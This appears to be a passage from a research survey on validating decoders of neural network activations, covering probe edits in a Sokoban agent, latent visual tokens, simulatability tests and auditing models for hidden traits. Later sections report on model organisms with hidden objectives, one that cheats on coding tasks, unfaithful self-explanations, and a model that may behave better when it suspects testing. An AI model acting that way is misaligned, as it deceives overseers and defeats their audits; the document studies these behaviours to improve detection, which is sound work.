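h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) · p/‖p‖²

Suppose p is (2, 0) and h is (3, 1), so the score p · h is 6. With α = 30, the edit adds (30 − 6) × (2, 0)/4 = (12, 0), which changes the activation to (15, 1) and its score to 30. Adding p alone would raise the score only to 10. The researchers also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

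For each case, they tried three alternatives, such as the three other directions in which a box could move. The table gives the average success rate and the share of cases where at least one of the three worked. The last column, calculated from the average success rate, is the share we would expect if the three attempts were independent.

| Probe | F1 | Average success | At least one of three worked | Expected from independent attempts |
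| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the more generous measure because the network seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck. The higher figures add little evidence for this, though it may be true, because they are close to what three attempts would give anyway. The 49.3% figure is more useful, and it is still good evidence that the network uses the decoded box plan, since each edit changed only one square and left contradictory information about the others.

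The content read by the agent probe is fairly easy to decode, but editing it has little effect. This seems to conflict with the success rates above 90% in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Later work on path channels, described below, suggests that the results differ because the agent's own path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The Agent-Shortcut levels test that situation, while the hard levels mix walking and pushing.

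The two groups also disagree about what the changing maps mean. Bush and colleagues describe a search that works forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and evaluates plans as it goes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value and didn't find one. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. Strong tests support the arrow map as a description of where the boxes will go, but they don't establish that the network compares alternative routes.

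### Tracing the arrows to the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the plan without a probe. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across all the squares. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and classified 59 as path channels. In a "right" box channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right.

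The researchers then erased what each group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute the values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5. Erasing a random selection of 37 path channels still lowered it by 41.3 points, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

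Editing the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier box probe. The difference may not mean much, because the probe was tested on hard levels and the channel edits mostly on medium ones. The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing the channels that collect the next action just before the output. Like an edit that only makes a word more likely, this shows control over the next output but doesn't show that the channels hold a plan.

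The weights show how the network extends a path. At every square, the network applies kernels, which are small grids of weights. With one type, a high value in a "right" channel raises the value one square further right, so the path grows step by step. Other kernels extend paths backwards from targets or turn corners. Obstacles put negative values into the path channels, and the kernels carry these back along the path. This removes its last few steps and lets another route develop. When two path segments conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

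This lets the network settle on a route without necessarily estimating the value of each complete plan, which may partly explain the disagreement about search. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested their account of the kernels by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. This helped the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards (including the outer walls). They found similar channels and kernels in four other trained networks.

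When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second move in a separate long-term channel until the first box has passed. The probe by Bush and colleagues gives only one arrow per square, for the next box, so its arrow map can be completely correct and still omit part of the plan.

### Visual tokens that the model doesn't need

Some vision-language models, which answer questions about images, produce latent tokens that are supposed to work like mental pictures. In training, each question comes with an intermediate image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the original. The model learns to produce latent tokens that resemble an encoding of this image before answering in words. Before treating a picture decoded from these tokens as showing the model's reasoning, researchers first need to check, as with text, whether the model's answers depend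 on the tokens.

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* reports this check for four models with 3 or 7 billion parameters: LanteRn, LVR, Monet and ILVR. The researchers replaced the latent tokens with random noise, zeros or an encoding of part of an unrelated image, or skipped them. They also supplied tokens made from the true intermediate image, which should improve accuracy if the only problem is the quality of the model's own tokens. The table shows accuracy on VisCoT, a dataset that marks the image region relevant to each question. The LanteRn and Monet figures are for the versions also trained with reinforcement learning.

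| Latent tokens supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| From the true intermediate image | 63% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| From an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
| Noise | 61% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 82% | 83% |

LVR's score rose four points with the true image and five with no latent tokens. Across three benchmarks and six model versions, a model's own tokens never did significantly better than every replacement.

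The researchers argue that one harmless replacement is enough to show that the model doesn't need its own tokens, because other replacements may do damage simply by being unfamiliar. On another benchmark, GQA, an earlier version of Monet scored 70.2% with its own tokens, 69.8% with tokens from unrelated images, and 33.1% when the tokens were skipped. It therefore needed something that looked like a normal latent token, but not the information specific to the question. The skipping test alone would have looked like strong evidence that it needed its own tokens.

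Picking the least harmful of four replacements biases the test towards finding no effect, and two of the benchmarks have fewer than 300 questions. But the VisCoT comparison used 3,000 questions, so a large benefit there is unlikely. Reporting how many answers changed, as Zhang and colleagues did for text models, would also help.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached much the same result in a separate study, *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*. They replaced every latent token in Monet with the same vector for every question. Accuracy rose by about half a point on a test of fine visual detail and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two others. They also tested Mirage, a model trained to plan a path around obstacles. Its final version scored 77.0% with its own tokens, 77.2% with identical ones and 76.2% with noise. Values close to zero cut the score to 35.5%, but the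 model had started repeating itself, so the drop seems to reflect damage rather than lost information.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a model to describe the intermediate images in words. When they rewrote its descriptions to lead to a wrong answer, accuracy on the visual detail test fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This confirms that the model uses the text, but the comparison with latent tokens is partly unfair because the rewritten descriptions pointed to a wrong answer, while the replacement tokens contained no relevant information. Using a description from an unrelated question would have been a closer match.

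Suppose a model answers that a cyclist's helmet is red, and a decoder turns its latent tokens into a clear picture of a red helmet. If the model still answers "red" when noise replaces the tokens, it must be getting the colour from the original photograph. The decoded picture agrees with the answer because both come from that photograph, so it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. It could still be a correct rendering of the tokens.

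Even that is doubtful for these models, because their tokens vary so little between questions. For LanteRn, the average cosine similarity between tokens from different questions was 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 for tokens made from the true images. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* also tested whether each model's tokens could be matched to the correct intermediate image among 300. The match was correct 0.3% of the time for LanteRn, the same as chance, and 3.3% of the time for the best model. Small differences between similar vectors can carry information, but if a decoder drew a detailed and different picture for each question, we would need evidence that the details came from the tokens.

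### Making the tokens necessary

The same researchers think the models ignore their latent tokens because a crop adds nothing to an image they already have. To test this, they retrained LanteRn in two ways. In the first, they masked the relevant region of the main image so that only the latent tokens could supply it. In the second, they used puzzles with Tetris-like shapes, where shape B is a rotated version of shape A and the model has to choose the option that rotates shape C in the same way. The intermediate image shows the correct rotation.

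| Latent tokens supplied | Original training | Masked images | Shape rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the true intermediate image | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| From an unrelated intermediate image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Placeholders, in a model trained with them | 79% | 59% | 34% |

On both new datasets, accuracy dropped sharply when the tokens didn't match the question, so these models can use visual tokens if the task requires them. But on the shape puzzles, the model had learned to use good tokens without learning to produce them. It scored only 33% with its own tokens, where guessing would give 25%.

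This makes the retrained model a useful test for a picture decoder, provided that the tester keeps the two sources of tokens separate. Drawing the correctly rotated shape from tokens made from the true image would show that the decoder can decode such tokens. It would be suspicious if the decoder drew the same shape from the model's own tokens, because those tokens barely help the model.

### Plausible details

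When an arrow is missing, a linear probe leaves a gap, but a generative decoder tends to fill it with something plausible because it has learned what complete images or sentences look like. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, turns written solutions into images of text and compresses these into sequences of codes from a set of 10,000. A language model learns to produce the codes before it answers. A separate decoder learns to turn the codes back into text without the question as input.

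In one problem, Eliza earns 10 dollars an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for 5 hours of overtime. The decoded solution has the right calculations, 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60, but it names the worker Ethan and mentions "comic pays". In another, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the decoder gives his weekly total as 540 miles instead of 540 metres. Chang and colleagues consider such errors inconsequential because the mathematical reasoning is intact.

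That is partly fair for these two problems. The decoder didn't see the question, so it probably got 40, 10 and 5 from the codes, and a name makes no difference to the multiplication. But the decoded text doesn't show which details came from the codes and which the decoder supplied. The same substitution would change the answer if a problem compared Eliza's pay with Ethan's, and so would "miles" in a problem about converting units. Someone reading a model's hidden reasoning about a real situation may care most about who it concerns.

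A third example, a word problem, is harder to dismiss. Carlos plants a lemon tree for 90 dollars. It grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for 1.50 dollars each, and costs 3 dollars a year to look after. The question is how many years pass before he makes money. The model correctly answers 1, but the decoded solution multiplies the cost of the tree by the price of a lemon to get 135, then multiplies that by 12. Chang and colleagues call this numerical reconstruction noise because the final answer is right.

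This treats correct numbers as evidence that the decoder reveals the reasoning, and incorrect numbers as harmless noise. By that standard, no decoded solution to a correctly answered problem could count against the decoder. The answer 1 is also easy to guess. The decoding may also be accurate, since the number of lemons may be missing from the codes. This problem comes from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in ordinary school problems with much larger ones. One version of the model scored 63.3% on the ordinary problems but only 18.3% on these. A comparison model that wrote out its steps fell less, from 81.2% to 53.4%. The codes may therefore often lose large numbers, which would be a fault in the model's reasoning and not just in the rendering.

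The changed-operand check could distinguish between these explanations if extended to names and units. If Eliza becomes Maria and the decoder still writes "Ethan", the decoder is supplying the name. If her overtime rate changes from 1.2 to 1.5 times the normal rate, the decoded 12 should become 15. The tester should report results separately for names, units and numbers, since a decoder may be reliable for one but useless for another.

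During reinforcement learning, a second language model receives the question and the decoded solution, and the main model earns a reward if the second model answers correctly. This encourages codes that decode into helpful solutions. But the second model also sees the question, so its accuracy means little without a comparison to its accuracy when it gets a decoded solution from another problem, or none.

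### Controls for generative decoders

The same problem occurs in reconstructing images from brain scans. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa and colleagues examined methods that use image generators to produce realistic reconstructions of what a person saw, and found that they did poorly on a different dataset. They suggest that the realistic results came from sorting the brain activity into familiar categories and using the generator to fill in the rest.

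Holding out whole categories can show whether a picture decoder is just drawing the nearest familiar shape. In the shape puzzles, the pieces have four, five or six squares, so a tester could train the decoder on pieces with four or five squares and test it on those with six. If it draws a neat five-square piece each time, it is substituting a shape from its training. Testing only on new puzzles with familiar pieces wouldn't reveal this.

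Another check is whether the decoded picture identifies the right original among several candidates. The result depends heavily on the choice of candidates. Suppose a decoder always gets the shape right but guesses its rotation, which is the only thing the puzzle asks about. It will score 100% if the four candidates are different shapes, but about 25% if they are the same shape in four different rotations. For Eliza's problem, good alternatives would differ only in the name, the hourly rate or the number of overtime hours.

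The tester should also run the decoder on inputs that contain no reasoning. For Discrete Latent Reasoning, these could be random sequences of codes, or real codes in a shuffled order. If the decoder still produces fluent solutions with correct sums, neither is evidence that its output reflects the model's reasoning. The tester should then give credit only for details that match the particular problem more often when decoded from real codes than from random ones.

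## Testing whether a reader can predict the model from the decoding

A rendering may be right in every detail and still not help a reader predict what the model will do. Simulatability measures how much a rendering improves a reader's predictions. The reader, who can be a person or another language model, sees an input and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the input, once without the rendering and once with it. The reader must predict the model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

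Most studies of this kind test explanations that a model writes about itself, not renderings of its activations. Their designs and controls still apply to decoders, and one August 2026 study tested activation decoders this way.

### The two-phase design

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed judging explanations by simulation in 2017. Hase and Bansal ran a two-phase version with people in 2020, and Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models' explanations in 2023. Hong and Roth (2026) point out in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that Chen and colleagues ran the test only once, with the explanation, so a reader who got 80% right might have done as well without it.

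Suppose a reader predicts the model's answers to 200 changed inputs and gets 124 right without the renderings and 142 right with them.

| | Right with rendering | Wrong with rendering | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right without rendering | 112 | 12 | 124 |
| Wrong without rendering | 30 | 46 | 76 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 62% to 71%, a gain of 9 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest possible gain. With A for accuracy, their normalized simulatability gain is

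NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

The NSG here is 0.09/0.38, or 24%. It helps compare readers with different baseline accuracy, but it is unstable when a reader is nearly perfect without renderings. If only 4 of the 200 predictions were wrong without renderings, correcting one of them would raise the NSG by 25 percentage points.

To check whether chance could explain the 9 points, the tester needs only the 42 predictions that changed between right and wrong. If the renderings made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur about 0.8% of the time. Treating the two phases as separate groups of 200 would give about 6%, because it ignores that both phases use the same questions. The paired test still assumes that the 200 cases are independent. If they are five changed versions of each of 40 originals,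 one misleading rendering can cause five wrong predictions, so the tester should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole originals.

The model's randomness also limits the gain. If it answers "yes" to a question in 80% of runs, even a perfect reader will mispredict about a fifth of them. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by sampling their answers repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations reached an NSG of 35.6%, while a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is weak evidence about an explanation, because both the answer and the explanation can change between runs.

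### Choosing the changed inputs

If the model keeps its original answer on 90% of the changed inputs, a reader can score 90% by repeating that answer. The changes therefore have to alter the model's answer in a good share of cases, while keeping the inputs close to the original. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. Predicting whether it would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would require knowing what weight it gives a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't cover.

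Mayne and colleagues used real records, such as descriptions of heart patients, and paired each with records that differed in at most two features. This avoids unrealistic combinations but limits the test to classification tasks with a fixed list of features.

A rendering may imply nothing about some changed inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore score an explanation only on inputs where it lets the reader make a confident prediction, and they use two measures. Precision is the share of these inputs on which the model does what the reader inferred. Generality is the variety of these inputs:

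generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of inputs

Suppose a model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. The reader will infer that it thinks starfish swim too. If the model then says they don't, the explanation loses precision, even though the model is right about starfish. An explanation that mentioned only dolphins would avoid this error but would apply to fewer questions. Generality is one minus the average pairwise similarity of the inputs an explanation applies to, so three inputs with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a generality of 0.2.

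Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended these measures to longer outputs. They split each explanation into small claims, for example that a summary should include the key event, and counted how many held for the model's output on a new input. For news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 and a generality of about 0.5. For medical suggestions, precision was 0.51 to 0.59 and generality was 0.20 to 0.26.

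These figures don't include a phase in which the reader predicts without the explanation. Almost any summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted that without the explanation. High precision shows that the model's behaviour matches the explanation, but a tester still needs to compare the two phases to show that the explanation helped the reader predict that behaviour.

### Separating information from persuasion

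A fluent rendering can make readers more confident without making them much more accurate. In Hong and Roth's study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions adapted from StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts to answer. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Judging by the results for each type of change, this is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. That would be good evidence of a small benefit if the explanations corrected 20 answers and spoiled 5, but chance could easily explain it if they corrected 60 and spoiled 45. The explanations did make some answers worse. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of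 a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

A third phase can help separate information from persuasion. The tester gives some readers a rendering taken from another input, ideally one on which the model gave the same answer, to make the mismatch less obvious. Suppose readers get 137 of the 200 predictions right with these borrowed renderings. Then 13 of the 18 extra correct predictions don't depend on the particular activation. They might come from general hints about the task or from thinking about the question for longer. If borrowed renderings also raise readers' confidence as much as real ones do, the increase in confidence comes from persuasion.

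Borrowed renderings don't control for information that a good reader could work out from the input. To control for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Claude 4.5 models' own explanations had an NSG of 30.2%, compared with 28.0% for the replacements. Across five model families, the replacements produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Mayne and colleagues emphasize the consistent remaining difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. For someone validating a decoder, it matters more that most of the gain required no such knowledge.

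### Answer leakage

A rendering can also help a reader predict the model's answer simply by containing that answer. This may have happened in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), where GPT-5-mini predicted how three small language models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of each model's answer to the first. The table shows the increase in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

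| Explanation given to the reader | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential single token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

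In one example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention such an office. The reader correctly predicts that the model will decline to answer, but the reasoning already gave the reader that answer. Llama's reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when the reader predicted the other two models, so about three quarters of its benefit seems to come from information about the passage.

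To check for leakage, the tester can give a separate reader the rendering and a list of possible answers, but no input. If this reader picks the model's new answer, the rendering probably contains it. The tester can then report the gain separately for renderings that leak and those that don't. Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed a leakage-adjusted score based on this idea in 2020. The check works poorly for yes/no questions because a guess is right half the time.

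The fluent rewrites were much less useful than the quoted sentences, even though the same method selected the evidence in both. So a tester shouldn't assume that turning a decoder's raw output into smooth prose will help the reader.

### When a model can stand in for a person

Using models as readers makes large tests practical, but models may not benefit from explanations to the same extent as people. In the StrategyQA study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The comparison isn't exact because the people saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the averages for the models cover three explained models.

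Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, which is worse than guessing yes or no at random. This is probably because model readers could decline to predict, which counted as an error, whereas people had to guess. If so, explanations could raise a model's score just by making it decline less often.

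Even on the same items, the model reader made the same prediction as people only about 60% of the time. Two readers who were each right 61% of the time and made unrelated errors would agree on 52% of yes/no questions. The agreement is too low for the model to replace human readers in that study.

Models seem better at checking whether an output matches an explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with each of three annotators ranged from 0.48 to 0.71, while the annotators' agreement with each other ranged from 0.35 to 0.71. For medical suggestions, GPT-4 Turbo did somewhat worse than the annotators.

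A tester who wants to use a model in place of human readers should first run both on a sample, under the same rules for guessing. The renderings should improve the model's guesses about as much as they improve people's, and the same renderings should help or mislead both. A model can match people's accuracy and still fail this test. If the eventual reader will be a model, such as an auditing agent, the tester should use that model, even if it doesn't guess the way people do.

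### Helpful and harmful explanations

Mayne and colleagues report the most positive results for self-explanations. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of original and changed inputs. Five models acted as readers, including some of the 18. Every model's explanations helped readers predict its behavior, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and an NSG of 11% to 37%.

However, all five readers made a wrong prediction after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the opposite.

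Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had less favourable results in a side experiment in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, where they trained two models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. The training used reports from an agent that had investigated such behaviour by editing prompts. Before training, the explanations didn't help any of five model readers. After training, they helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and that only strong readers were capable enough to act on them.

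The two results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues studied routine classifications, where sensible reasons often predict the answer, and their readers weren't the strongest models available. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was surprising, and their strong readers could already predict much of it from the conversation. People are likely to use decoders on puzzling behaviour, so the second setting seems closer to actual use. Tests should also include a strong reader, because a gain for a weak reader may disappear or reverse with a stronger one.

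Training a model's explanations to pass this kind of test can produce narrow improvements. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model when its written reasoning let a reader predict its answers to changed inputs. Some inputs contained planted cues, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. Training improved detection of the cues' influence by about 35 points, on a score that reflects both correct detections and false alarms. On more general changes, prediction improved by about 2 points.

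On two of the four datasets with general changes, the reader's predictions improved mainly because the model's answers had become more predictable, since a reader who saw only the answers also improved. On the other two, the benefit from the reasoning rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. A developer who trains a decoder together with its target model should therefore repeat the phase without renderings after training, because a more predictable model could otherwise be mistaken for a better decoder.

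### Activation decoders put to this test

An earlier form of simulation scoring tested descriptions of single neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what a neuron responds to, then use that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. A high score shows that the description helps predict the neuron's activations, but not that it helps a reader predict the model's answers.

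Karvonen and colleagues tested the latter for an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder. They started from unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, when Gemma-3-27B described a function called randomNum(max, min), it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After an agent renamed the parameters to a and b, it misstated the range in one of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turned each edit into a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. A model acting as the reader saw the conversation and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also query one of the decoders up to five times. The table shows the AUC on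 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the decoders helped any reader predict the model, and two of them clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. More queries didn't help Opus either, and the result was the same with a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B.

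The decoders did affect the readers' predictions. With the NLA, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The overall score alone would not have shown either change.

NLA descriptions usually mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 edits that had an effect. Weaker clues to a connection were more common, but added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation.

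This result is strong evidence against assuming that success on model organisms will extend to ordinary behaviour. An auditor can spot a hidden objective because it can appear in a rendering as something absent from the prompt. In these tests, the cause was usually a feature of the prompt, and the reader needed to know which feature mattered. The result is less informative about latent reasoning that leaves no trace in the conversation, where a reader without the decoder would have less evidence to use.

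### Adapting the test to latent reasoning

A test of latent reasoning needs cases where a reader can't confidently predict the model from the input and answer alone, but a correct rendering would help. A model that correctly answers 70 to Carmen's problem is a poor case. The rendering "the model is holding 30" may be true, but a reader who can multiply doesn't need it to predict how the answer will change if Carmen solves 9 sudokus instead of 8.

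Now suppose the model answers 68. It may have got 28 for 10 × 3, or 38 for 5 × 8. If the fault is limited to that one multiplication, its answer with 9 sudokus will be 28 + 45 = 73 in the first case and 30 + 45 = 75 in the second. A reader who sees 28 in the rendering can predict 73. A network with a planted fault would provide many such cases with a known explanation.

The tester can also use shortcuts. On PrOntoQA, a model can find the answer by counting how often the question mentions each category, without deducing anything. The tester can add irrelevant facts so that the wrong category appears more often. A reader who knows only that the model answered the original question correctly will probably predict another correct answer, but a reader who also has a rendering that describes the counting can predict the mistake.

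The rest of the procedure needs a few changes for decoders:

- The decoder should read only the run on the original input. Activations from the changed run could contain the new answer, and the test would then measure recovery instead of prediction.
- The tester should fix the layers, positions and questions in advance, or let the reader choose them within a set limit. Selecting the most helpful rendering after seeing the new answer would inflate the gain.
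- For the borrowed renderings, the decoder should process activations from another input while its prompt stays the same.
- As the text-only baseline, another group of readers should get an explanation that a language model wrote from the input and answer alone.

Activation decoders have one advantage over self-explanations because they can be used on a run in which nobody asked the model to explain itself. Asking for an explanation can change how well the model performs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes.

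Even a well-controlled gain in prediction accuracy doesn't show that the rendering is true. Sun and Toneva's counting networks give the same answers as the sorting networks, so the rendering "it sorts the list and compares it with the expected order" would help a reader predict the counting networks' answers. But it would be a false description of how they reach those answers, and it would mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of editing their activations.

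A true description can also lead a reader to a wrong prediction. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, Gemma had to request a streamer's channel and filled in "xqc", copying a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which may have been true of the activation, since xqc is a famous streamer. But from those descriptions, the reader wrongly predicted that changing the default would not change what Gemma filled in.

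## Applying a validated decoder to a model whose reasoning is unknown

Tests with known answers show how well a decoder works on the models in those tests. Nobody knows the right answer for a production model, so an auditor who relies on the test score assumes that it carries over. The auditor can check part of that assumption in advance.

### When a test score carries over

The production model's activations have to resemble the ones the decoder learned to read. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this with the NLAs released for four open models. They applied the verbalizers, without retraining, to twelve fine-tuned copies of the models, each of which hints at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never says it. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. When all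 copies of a base model were given the same text, the descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most, a difference that text inversion can't explain.

These copies differ from the originals only by a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, so the result may not extend to a model that has been trained much further. Measuring FVE on the production model is a partial check. A drop from 0.75 to 0.40 would be a clear warning, but a stable FVE wouldn't show that the descriptions are still true.

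The content decoded in the validation test also has to be similar to the reasoning being studied. A description can convey a secret word by naming it, while the reason for an answer usually links several concepts. It also matters whether the test scored identification or description. Denamganaï cites an early decoder by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes still classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

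A score also applies only to the layer where it was measured. Each of the released NLAs reads one layer, about two thirds of the way through its model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models that switch languages when a planted phrase appears, and finds that information about the phrase forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model. A decoder validated two thirds of the way through would need a new test before being used on those earlier layers.

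Finally, training must not have made the test model unusually readable. Wang and colleagues' measures of naturalness can help here, and there is now some direct evidence about the reward-model sycophant. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined it with the Jacobian lens, a version of vocabulary projection. For each layer, the method averages over 1,000 prompts how a small change in an activation affects the final-layer activations at the same and later positions. This average is a matrix J, and the readout for an activation h is

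lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's output matrix and norm is the rescaling the model applies before it. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later.

"Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of the sycophant's responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. Auditing this organism may therefore be easier than auditing a model whose hidden objective is active only on relevant prompts. In a second organism, which cheats on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared after training on synthetic documents about cheating but before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. A decoder could pass a test on that organism by detecting the subject of the documents.

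### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a decoder catches 90% of hidden traits and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. An auditor applies it to 10,000 models, of which 1% have a hidden trait.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden trait | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No hidden trait | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. In a test with equal numbers of models with and without a trait, 95% of the same decoder's alarms would be right. With s for the catch rate, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the share of models with a trait,

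share of alarms that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be right when p is 1%. A tester would need to check about 330 harmless models without a false alarm to show this with 95% confidence. Treutlein and colleagues' auditors cleared both of their harmless models, but two results are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

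The rate can also vary between traits. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions rarely contained wrong secret words, apart from a few generic ones. For organisms based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret. A decoder that produces "book" this often will also do well on the organism whose secret is "book", so its success there is weak evidence that it detected the secret.

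The absence of an alarm can also be weak evidence. Anthropic's summary of the NLA research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditing agents with an NLA but no training data found the sycophant's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% without the NLA. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has such a motivation, one run that finds nothing lowers it only to about 8.6%, even with a 15% catch rate and no false alarms.

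After a decoder flags a model, a second test helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, a model flagged by both would have a hidden trait 77% of the time. Another decoder with similar training would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes, so the auditor needs a different kind of evidence.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

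Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the fullest attempt to validate a decoder without direct access to the truth, in a study of whether Opus 4.6 privately suspects it is being tested. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. They used three manipulations that should raise or lower the model's suspicion.

For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and another model graded whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. The grader agreed with human grading on 97% of 186 descriptions.

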